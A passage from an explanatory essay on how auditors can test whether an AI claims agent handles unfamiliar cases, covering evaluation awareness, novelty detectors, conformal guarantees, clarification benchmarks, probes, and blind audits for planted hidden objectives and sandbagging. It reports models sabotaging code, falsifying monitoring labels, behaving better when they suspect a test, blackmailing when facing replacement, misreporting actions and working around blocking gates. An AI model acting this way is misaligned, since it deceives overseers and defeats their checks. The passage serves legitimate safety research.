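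- **Misconduct at work.** Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes four case studies from July 2026, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.
- **Tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than the other leading models tested on computer tasks. The testers used a generic harness and left out the extra protections that customers normally get.

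Case studies establish that something can happen, but not how often. Tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour can show which of several models misbehaves least, but the failure rate does not apply to ordinary work. Refusals weaken the evidence from a clean record, because they do not show whether the agent would have done the work honestly. If an agent refused 60 of 100 such tasks and did the other 40 honestly, an auditor could claim with 95% confidence only that its sabotage rate on the tasks it accepts is below about 7%. With 100 honest completions, the limit would be about 3%.

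Generated scenarios make an audit less limited by its designer's imagination, because the auditor no longer has to foresee each case. A model asked for household losses that fit no heading might well propose a lock that stops working when its maker goes out of business. But Park and colleagues warn that automated attackers may share the blind spots of the models they test. If the generator and the claims agent learned from similar text, the generator may tend to propose cases that the agent can already handle. A thousand generated claims may also be variations on a few dozen ideas, so the auditor should count the distinct ideas.

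An easy check is to ask experienced handlers for the strangest claims they remember and count how many have a counterpart among the generated ones. If the generator missed half of them, it has probably missed many others that nobody remembers, and even full coverage would show only that it can match the handlers' experience.

### When the agent recognises a test

All these methods rely on the assumption that the agent behaves in a test as it would at work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, leading models distinguished test conversations from real ones much better than chance. Some also remark unprompted in their written reasoning that a situation looks staged, and in some experiments models behaved better when they thought so. The rates vary greatly with the model and the test.

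Passing an audit is weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent mishandles 1% of cases at work, recognises 90% of tests, and behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises. It would then fail 0.1% of audit trials and have a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, compared with 5% if it never recognised a test. To support the claim that its failure rate at work is below 1%, the auditor would need 2,995 clean trials instead of 299. If the agent recognised every test, no number of clean trials would support that claim.

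The pass still shows that the agent can settle the lock claim sensibly, even if it did so because it suspected an examiner was watching. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens evidence of propensity much more than evidence of capability. Similarly, a pilot's announced check is better evidence of how well the pilot can fly than of how the pilot usually flies. Awareness can also make failures misleading, because an agent that believes a scenario is fictional may take a risk that it would avoid with a real customer's money.

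Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by building cases from real files and placing them in the agent's ordinary queue. They can also run the same case in an obviously artificial form and a realistic one. If the agent does much better in the artificial version, its good conduct probably depends on recognising the test. Matching results offer some reassurance, though the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. Auditors can also check the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but it may have suspected one without writing so.

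Unfamiliar cases are especially hard to pass off as real, because their strangeness suggests a test. The claims agent mostly handles burst pipes and broken windows, so a letter about a bankrupt lock maker may look like something an examiner invented. An agent that took every odd claim for a test might treat real odd claims with the same care, which would suit the insurer. Or it might decide that the customer does not exist and that no children need a bed tonight. An auditor who sees only the decision on a staged claim can't tell which of these habits the agent has.

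## Whether an agent recognises a situation it was not prepared for

It seems easier to show that the claims agent notices unfamiliar cases and uses its fallback than to show that it decides them well, because the first doesn't require agreement on the right decision. The agent may notice these cases itself, or a separate program, called a detector, may do so.

### How a detector spots an unfamiliar case

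Most detectors give each case a score and flag the case if the score crosses a threshold. One kind of score uses the confidence of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories it has learned. The classifier gives each category a probability, and the detector flags the case if even the highest probability is low. For another kind of score, a neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called features, and the detector flags cases whose features lie far from those of the training cases. A detector can also run several separately trained models and flag the cases on which they disagree.

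*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures novelty. Low confidence means the classifier can't choose between the categories it knows, which may happen in a familiar case, such as a damp patch that could come from a storm or a burst pipe. The classifier may also be confident about an unfamiliar case. The claims agent could give "theft" a probability of 97% for the lock claim because theft is the only heading under which locks often appear.

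Distance-based novelty scores fail when the network has not learned the features that would set the new case apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily. A randomly chosen dog picture scored as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar picture only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because they have all learned from the same categories and may all confidently put the new case in the same wrong category.

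### Ten thousand claims

A detector for novel cases can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are novel, and the agent errs on 40% of the novel ones. Without a detector, it makes 200 errors. Now suppose a detector catches 80% of novel claims and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The insurer sends the 875 flagged claims, 400 novel and 475 familiar, to a person, and the agent handles the other 100 novel claims alone. If it errs on 40% of those too, it makes 40 errors on novel claims instead of 200.

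The insurer could lower the threshold to catch more novel claims. If the detector then caught 95% of them but flagged 20% of familiar ones, the agent's errors would fall to 10, and people would have to read 2,375 claims. That is 50 extra referrals for each extra error avoided, which may be worthwhile for coverage disputes but not for broken windows. The rarer novel claims are, the worse this ratio gets. If one claim in 50,000 is like the lock maker's, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 2,500 familiar claims for each such claim.

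The 80% is the weakest figure in the calculation, because the auditor can measure it only on novel claims that somebody has already collected or invented. Real novelties may be less conspicuous:

| Share of real novelties caught | Claims sent to a person | Novel claims missed | Errors on novel claims the agent handles alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 875 | 100 | 40 |
| 50% | 725 | 250 | 100 |
| 20% | 575 | 400 | 160 |
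| 5% | 500 | 475 | 190 |

At 5%, the detector is useless because it flags novel claims no more often than familiar ones. At first, though, the insurer would see only a shorter queue of referrals, which would look like an improvement.

Li and colleagues tuned a detector by selecting the features that best separated one set of unfamiliar pictures from the familiar ones. Detection improved on that set but got worse on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals. An auditor who tunes a detector on invented claims about bankrupt suppliers may likewise make it worse at spotting a new kind of fraud.

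The missed claims may also be harder than average. An agent that notices nothing odd about a claim has probably misunderstood it, so its error rate on the 100 missed claims could be 70% rather than 40%. It would then make 70 errors on those claims even if the detector did catch 80%.

### Answering only when confident enough

In selective prediction, an agent answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise refers the case. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, traces such rules to work by Chow in 1970. For example, if an agent decides insurance claims, and a wrong decision costs the insurer £400 on average while a referral costs £20, the agent should refer any claim on which its chance of error exceeds 5%. As it refers more claims, it should make fewer errors on the rest.

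The rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. A calibrated agent that settles 8,000 claims at an average confidence of 98% should get about 160 wrong. To check calibration, an auditor can group past decisions by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap between the two is called the expected calibration error.

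In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) present an AI auditor that simulates changes such as dimmer light or a different zoom. The auditor found that a melanoma classifier of prize-winning standard was systematically overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.11. They also trained networks to find cancer in tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a fifth, which prepared its slides differently. The squared error of the networks' predicted probabilities rose by 22% on average.

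Calibration at the old hospitals therefore didn't carry over to the new one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration got worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly held up. It also cites evidence that larger models, trained on more data, tend to be better calibrated in new settings. So an insurer may get more reliable confidence scores from a newer model, but the auditor still has to measure calibration on unfamiliar claims, where the rule matters most.

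### When a detector can be learned at all

A detector normally learns from familiar cases alone, because nobody has examples of the novel ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when this can work. They call detection learnable if some method gets as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and novel cases that might arise.

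Fang and colleagues prove that a detector of novel cases can't be learned if the range of combinations of familiar and novel cases is unrestricted. Familiar and novel cases may overlap, so that the same claim could be either. The court ruling on the exclusion clause creates such an overlap, since April's claims look exactly like March's and no detector that reads only the claims can tell them apart. Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, because the familiar examples fit many boundaries and don't show which is right. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

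Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a condition that is easier to picture. Suppose every novel case lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept cases within τ of a training example as familiar and flag the rest. It will never miss a novel case, but it will raise many false alarms at first. These become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. If that region has a limited size, one can state in advance how many examples are enough.

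To apply the theorem, the insurer has to find a measure of distance that puts the lock claim far from every theft, which is the hard part. A letter about electronic locks that shut a family out is close in vocabulary to a letter about a burglar who broke the locks. The claim in which a storm, a burglar and the rain each did some damage is close to three familiar kinds of claim. Somebody also has to know τ, a fact about novel cases that nobody can learn from the training examples.

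### What a conformal guarantee requires

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. In conformal prediction, the agent gives a list of possible answers instead of one, and the method guarantees that the list contains the right answer in, say, at least 90% of cases.

Suppose the auditor has 99 marked claims. Each gets a strangeness score, which is high if the agent gave the right answer a low probability, and the auditor takes the 90th lowest score as the limit. For a new claim, the agent lists every answer whose score is within the limit. If the new claim comes from the same source as the 99, its right answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so the list has at least a 90% chance of including the right answer. The agent can act if the list has one entry and refer the claim if it has several.

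This works even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated. But it requires the new claim to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that only chance determines which of the 100 came last. The lock claim isn't exchangeable with 99 claims for burst pipes and broken windows, so its score could fall anywhere in the ranking, and the right answer may not be among those the agent considers. The guarantee is also an average over all claims. If 5% of claims were novel and the lists were wrong for all of them, the 90% guarantee would still hold as long as the lists were right for about 95% of familiar claims.

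Ray studies gates that check an agent's actions, such as payments, and block the harmful ones before they happen. A conformal certificate for such a gate requires the harmful actions used for calibration to be exchangeable with those that arise in use. Sometimes the gate can meet the certificate only by blocking every action, which is safe but would leave an insurer's claims agent unable to pay any claims.

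An auditor who expects the cases to change can restore the guarantee by marking some of the new ones, but only once they have arrived. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that old marked cases and new unmarked ones aren't enough if the change could be of any kind and the guarantee has to be useful for each category separately. Under some technical conditions, the number of new cases to mark grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error means marking four times as many. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a situation in which the inputs stay the same but some of the right answers change at random. A modest marked sample can reveal the new, lower accuracy, which no study of the inputs could.

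### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

Marking is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy on new cases without it. Across many datasets, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, and after a suitable rescaling the two accuracies fall close to a straight line. Finding that line normally requires marked new cases. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other on familiar data is plotted against their rate of agreement on new data, the points often fall close to the same line. Measuring agreement requires no reference answers, so the line can then be estimated without marking new cases.

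A tester trains several networks, measures their agreement on both sets of data, and fits

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The tester then puts a network's accuracy on familiar data into the same formula to estimate its accuracy on new data. One of the tests used photographs with artificial fog. For a network that is 95% accurate on clear pictures, the line fitted to agreement implies 88.3% in fog, and the line fitted to real accuracy implies 87.4%. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by two percentage points or less on average.

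The pattern did not hold for tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital or for photographs from wildlife cameras. In both cases, accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to accuracy on new data, and agreement on familiar data was also a poor guide to agreement on new data. A tester can measure agreement without reference answers and so see when the pattern fails, which is an advantage over most other estimates.

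Lightly adapted copies of one large pretrained model are often so alike that they agree even when they are wrong, which makes accuracy estimates based on their agreement too high. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that on corrupted images the estimates were off by about 37% in relative terms when the copies differed only in the order of their training data. When each copy started with a different random final layer, the error fell to about 15%. Insurers that adapt a model they bought would face this problem.

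Bad training data can even reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the right label. When they also corrupted many of the labels and the networks memorised them, the networks that did best on familiar data did worst on new data. The reversal disappeared if training stopped before the networks had memorised the errors. An insurer's old files also contain wrong decisions and misleading clues, such as the fraud team's template.

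The method would also fail after the court ruling. Models all trained on claims settled before April would agree with each other just as often, so the estimate would stay high even while the agent wrongly refused nearly a third of claims. Even where the method works, it gives only an average over a batch of new cases. An insurer could use it to learn that the agent is probably less accurate on claims from a newly acquired company, but not to judge whether to trust the agent's decision about the locks.

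### Whether language-model agents stop and ask

A language-model agent can also read the claim, see that the instructions don't cover it, and write to a person. Three tests published in 2026 examined how often agents do this when something is missing or wrong.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential pieces of information removed or made unclear. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents had a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The other three models also did far worse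 when they had to ask.

Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read just the task description. Most of the gaps became apparent only after it started work, which is another reason not to rely on written dilemmas.

Trinh and colleagues score an agent by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it finds and the share of its questions that are relevant. This score is low if either share is low, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that finds four gaps out of five by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. They also trained a smaller model to raise this score. It learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement on one type of task carried over to the other. Training can therefore change such models' habit of guessing.

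*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but in the other a single change, such as a conflict between two records, means it should refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1% of the others. They were no better at holding back when the task would change something, such as a bank balance, than when it only required a report.

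Some of these failures would matter more to an insurer than others. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user about the problem. In 19.7% it carried on, and in 2.6% it took the critical action and then wrote as if it had held back. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before discovering that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the customer without a flight. Where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failing agents had already received the evidence from one of their tools and went ahead anyway, so a better detector would not have helped much in those cases.

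In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, context or restriction was unclear or missing. When the goal was missing, agents completed only 13.8% of tasks, so a user would soon notice the problem. When the wording of a restriction was ambiguous, they completed 72.3%, nearly as many as with full instructions, but complied with the intended restriction in only 46.6% of runs. A user who saw that the task was finished would have no reason to check for a violation.

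No run succeeded when the instructions omitted the restriction altogether, but this is weak evidence about the agents' judgement, since they could hardly obey a rule they had not received. They also rarely asked about unclear restrictions, which is better evidence of poor judgement. How often they asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions in one harness, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

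None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so current agents may do better. But Liu and colleagues found that newer models in some families had become better at acting but worse at holding back, so progress on ordinary tasks isn't a reason to assume that current agents do.

### Auditing the fallback

A flag from any of these methods shows only that a case is unusual, not that the agent will get it wrong. Flehmig and colleagues point out that many detectors react more strongly to changes in appearance than to new categories, so an insurer that redesigned its claim form could get many alarms about familiar claims, such as those for burst pipes. They propose that each alarm trigger a report on how the agent is handling the case, such as its written reasoning, so that a human operator can decide whether to step in. They had not yet tested this, and it suits only decisions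 that can wait for a person.

Another approach is to raise an alarm only when performance has dropped. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents such a test and proves that, when performance has not dropped, the chance of a false alarm stays below a level the user chooses. But the test evaluates a sample of new cases together, so it would not help with a single strange claim.

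People also make mistakes with flagged cases. In the example of 10,000 claims, more than half of the 875 referrals are ordinary, and a handler who has approved thirty in a row may approve the next without reading it properly. If handlers err on 10% of the 400 novel claims they receive, that adds 40 errors to the agent's 40, and the detector has prevented 120 errors rather than 160. The auditor has to measure the handlers' error rate under a realistic workload, because a specialist who sees five claims at leisure will do better than a team clearing hundreds.

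An agent can do harm by stopping, as driverless cars have done by halting in traffic. If the claims agent refers the lock claim at seven on a Friday evening and does nothing else, the children have nowhere to sleep. The last stage of its licence therefore lets it spend money on urgent needs before it refers a claim. The timing of a stop matters just as much, so an agent should check for anything that could make it stop before it takes a step it can't reverse. The agents that cancelled the flight failed to do this.

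The auditor also needs to watch the agent with the fallback switched on. Ray shows that once a gate starts blocking actions, an auditor may no longer be able to tell from recordings of the agent without the gate how safe or useful the agent and gate will be together, because the agent responds to being blocked. In one case Liu and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.7 could not use a required verification tool and worked around this with another tool. If the gate blocks a claims agent's payment, the agent might split it into two smaller ones.

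An agent could refer all 59 invented claims in its licensing examination, and the fallback would still fail if nobody opened the referrals until Monday. The auditor should therefore follow each invented claim from arrival until somebody has dealt with it, and record what the agent did before it stopped, what it told the customer, how long the claim waited and what the handler decided. Some of the claims should arrive at night, or on the day after a storm, when the queue is full.

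## Evidence from an agent's internals and training

An auditor who follows invented claims through the office learns only what happens to claims that somebody thought of. To draw conclusions about other claims, the auditor needs to know what produces the agent's decisions. For example, an auditor who knew that the claims agent bases its decisions on a policy's purpose could predict that it would not file the lock claim under theft, even if no test had mentioned a lock. Routine decisions can't show whether the agent works this way, because an agent that picks the nearest heading would make the same ones. Auditors have therefore begun to examine the agent's internal workings and the material it learned from.

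### Reading an activation and changing it

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which eventually determine the next word. Researchers have several ways to make sense of them:

- A **probe** is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. The insurer could record activations while the agent handles claims that fit a heading and claims that don't, then train a probe to tell the two apart.
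- A **feature** is a pattern in the activations that tends to appear with a particular concept, such as theft. A program called a sparse autoencoder can find features without anyone listing the concepts in advance.
- An **intervention** changes an activation to see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

A probe or a feature can show that information is present in the agent. The agent may not use that information, and an intervention tests whether it does.

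Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied both steps to a rhyme. In their tool, one language model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to include much of the information in the activation.

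They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". It finished the second line with "rabbit". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. To check, the researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations and subtracted the original from the edited one to get a direction, Δ. They then pushed the model's activation at the line break, h, in that direction:

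h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers and α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is evidence that the plan helped to cause the rhyme. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, so the description had captured only part of what determined the ending. The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, they might name a king whom the text never mentions.

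Another of their cases is closer to what an auditor needs. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as someone whose first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A tester who knows the cause can predict the same fault in languages nobody has tested.

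### Blind searches for a planted objective

Nobody knows the true explanation of an ordinary model's behaviour, so researchers test auditing methods by planting an explanation and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to hide the beliefs. One of them, listed in *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of them detected the hidden objective, which was to exploit the reward models' supposed preferences.

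A team that finds such an objective can predict behaviour it has not seen, such as chocolate in a dish nobody has asked about. The exercise therefore shows that auditors can sometimes discover a cause that also affects behaviour outside their tests. But with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams were also looking for a single hidden aim, and an agent can misjudge the lock claim without having one.

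People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave it to AI auditors. A single auditor succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many auditors raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining internals and for searching the training data were crucial to success. The researchers had also used this game to develop the auditors, so the results may be better than they would be on a new model.

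Sheshadri and colleagues used a wider set of 56 target models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI auditor could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With conversation alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many fragments of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the target's internals helped on some models but never did as well overall. In one group of runs, the auditor found a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts when it was shown features about regulation, compared with one of 16 without them. Two tools that didn't use internals helped it find the bias in 15.

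Success depended as much on how the developer had planted and hidden the behaviour as on the tools. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An insurer wouldn't know which group its claims agent resembled, so it couldn't apply either figure to an audit of that agent.

Other exercises asked auditors to sort suspect models from innocent ones:

- **Hidden ability.** For Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, UK AISI staff and others examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests. They classified one of the five correctly, and two after they gained permission to train the models. Coin tosses would have averaged two and a half.
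- **Open sabotage.** Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a researcher with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs among five models and cleared the other two. The automated auditor alone caught only one. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts per audit.

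Auditors can also raise false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had an auditor look for hidden quirks in a model that had none. Under two sets of instructions to the model, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk only about half the time. Under instructions that forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely reached that conclusion. If 10 of 100 models had a hidden objective, an auditor that flagged all 10 and half of the other 90 would raise 55 alarms, 45 of them false.

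The faults in all these models were planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied faults that had arisen naturally, and asked whether internal tools help anyone predict how a model will behave when a case is altered. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although they did not set the limits of the result. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts.

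Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments, then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations gave the predictor no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behaviour, but their output almost never identified the detail as the cause. The researchers excluded interventions because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations could essentially run the experiment itself.

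This result is more discouraging for the insurer than those of the blind exercises, because the insurer's auditor also needs to predict how an ordinary agent will behave when the case changes. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of these experiments, the models became better at predicting their own behaviour, even on prompts from a different source.

### Sixty thousand cases from the right place

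Srivastava's bounds on black-box testing depend on how rarely the tests include trigger cases. Srivastava also considers an auditor who has a probe that detects these cases. Let α₁ be the share of trigger cases that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other cases that it does not flag. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case has γ = 0.8.

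The auditor runs the probe on a sample of cases from use and corrects for its mistakes:

estimated share of trigger cases = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / γ.

If this probe flags 18% of claims, the estimate is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8, or 10%. The auditor combines it with the average harm in each type of case to estimate the risk. Srivastava states that the result will be within ε of the true risk, with probability at least 1 − η, if the number of cases is at least

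18/(γ²ε²) × ln(12/η).

For γ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is 11,250 × 5.48, or about 62,000. The formula doesn't include the rarity of trigger cases in the tests, but the theorem requires 62,000 cases drawn at random from the deployment setting as well as 62,000 from the tests. An auditor who can't sample unforeseen claims can't meet that condition, so the probe doesn't get around the earlier limits. Srivastava allows a substitute sample if the auditor knows how far it differs from real use, but nobody knows that for unforeseen claims.

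An auditor who could draw cases from the agent's actual use might not need the probe. If people could mark the agent's decisions in those cases, only about 740 would be needed for the same precision, by the standard inequality behind Srivastava's proof. The probe would still help where such cases are plentiful but marking them is expensive.

The theorem is also flawed because its correction for average harm omits a weighting that the proof uses. Suppose 10% of cases are triggers, both in testing and in use, and the agent always does maximum harm in them and none elsewhere. The true risk is 10%, but with the 90% probe, Srivastava's formulas give about 1.2%, however many cases the auditor collects. Restoring the weighting fixes this example, but the paper's figure of 62,000 is not an established requirement.

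### Probes that meet something new

Even a corrected formula would need the probe's accuracy on the cases being audited, but the auditor has measured it only on familiar cases. Suppose the 90% probe catches only half of an unfamiliar type of trigger case. If such cases make up 10% of claims, the probe will flag 14% of all claims, and the auditor will estimate the share of trigger cases at 5%. The auditor cannot tell from the activations that this estimate is half the true share.

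Experiments with probes for deception suggest that this worry is realistic. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that such probes respond to misleading cues and flag honest answers even in simple situations. They measured performance by the chance that a probe scores a deceptive answer higher than an honest one. The best single probe raised this chance by about three percentage points over their baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by about eleven, but they made that choice after seeing the results. They advise organisations to choose a probe that suits the type of deception they fear, but this doesn't help with types that nobody has thought of.

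In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, probes correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models, where reading its answers had failed to reveal it. The probes also raised false alarms about models with harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A probe for unfamiliar claims could likewise flag a claim for its unusual writing style and miss one that describes an unusual loss.

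### What the agent was taught

An auditor can also examine what the agent learned from. As the opening section described, Askell and Carlsmith mostly favour judgement over rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* adds that a model needs to understand the reasons for its instructions to apply broad principles to new cases.

Besides being predictable, rules don't require anyone to trust the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make a model harder to manipulate. Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules make sense where errors are severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. If customers learn that the claims agent pays hotel bills out of compassion, some will falsely claim to have children with them. A fixed limit of £500 makes that less profitable. The auditor is still trying to find out whether the agent's judgement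 is robust enough, so the insurer can't use the constitution to settle the choice between rules and judgement.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 sample responses to similar situations, in all of which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the sample responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

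Because those training situations closely resembled the tests, the researchers built another set in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on three million tokens (short pieces of text) from this set worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of situations like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

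Training an agent on situations that resemble a test can also make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. An auditor should therefore ask the developer which tests the training resembled, and give less weight to the results of those tests.

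A smaller experiment shows how an auditor can use a training record to distinguish between explanations when behaviour cannot. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Like the green emeralds, the cheese conversations fitted both explanations. Afterwards, the first copy also preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions. An auditor who had read the documents could have predicted how each copy would answer on other subjects.

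The same researchers tried the method on models that acted as a company's email agent and discovered that they might be replaced. The sample conversations in training were single exchanges, while the tests were long tasks with tools. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of tests before the training and in 5% after training on both explanatory documents and sample conversations. Without the documents, but with reasoning included in the samples, the rate was 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the three rates were 54%, 7% and 14%. Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when it was trained on far more sample conversations that included reasoning.

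One experiment compared three versions of a document with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules of about the same total length as the explanations. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the bare rules, but explanations were better than subrules at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The experiment supports explaining rules, but it doesn't show that an agent with well-explained values will always do better than one with a thorough rulebook.

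The models hadn't met this kind of test before, which makes the results better evidence than more routine cases would provide. But nearly everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't blackmail its employer, while the lock claim requires a choice between several defensible decisions. The tests also cover only situations that researchers thought of. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out that their tests missed situations in which Claude would do harm. Anthropic's July 2026 case studies found misconduct in other simulated workplaces even after models had improved on the blackmail tests.

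### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step, like the dependability cases that Tate and colleagues proposed for machines. Developers already make such arguments. Treutlein and colleagues explain that Anthropic cites its pre-release audits as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage the company. Their exercise with the three saboteurs tested how strong that evidence is. Because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, the exercise supports only the claim that the models are unlikely to sabotage the company openly.

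For the last stage of the claims agent's licence, which lets it spend up to £500 on urgent needs, a safety case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides invented claims soundly | A panel finds all 59 decisions defensible | The agent recognised the tests, or the panel shares a mistake |
| It does so by considering what the policy is for | Changing an activation linked to the policy's purpose changes the decision; the training explained that purpose | The activation is only part of the cause |
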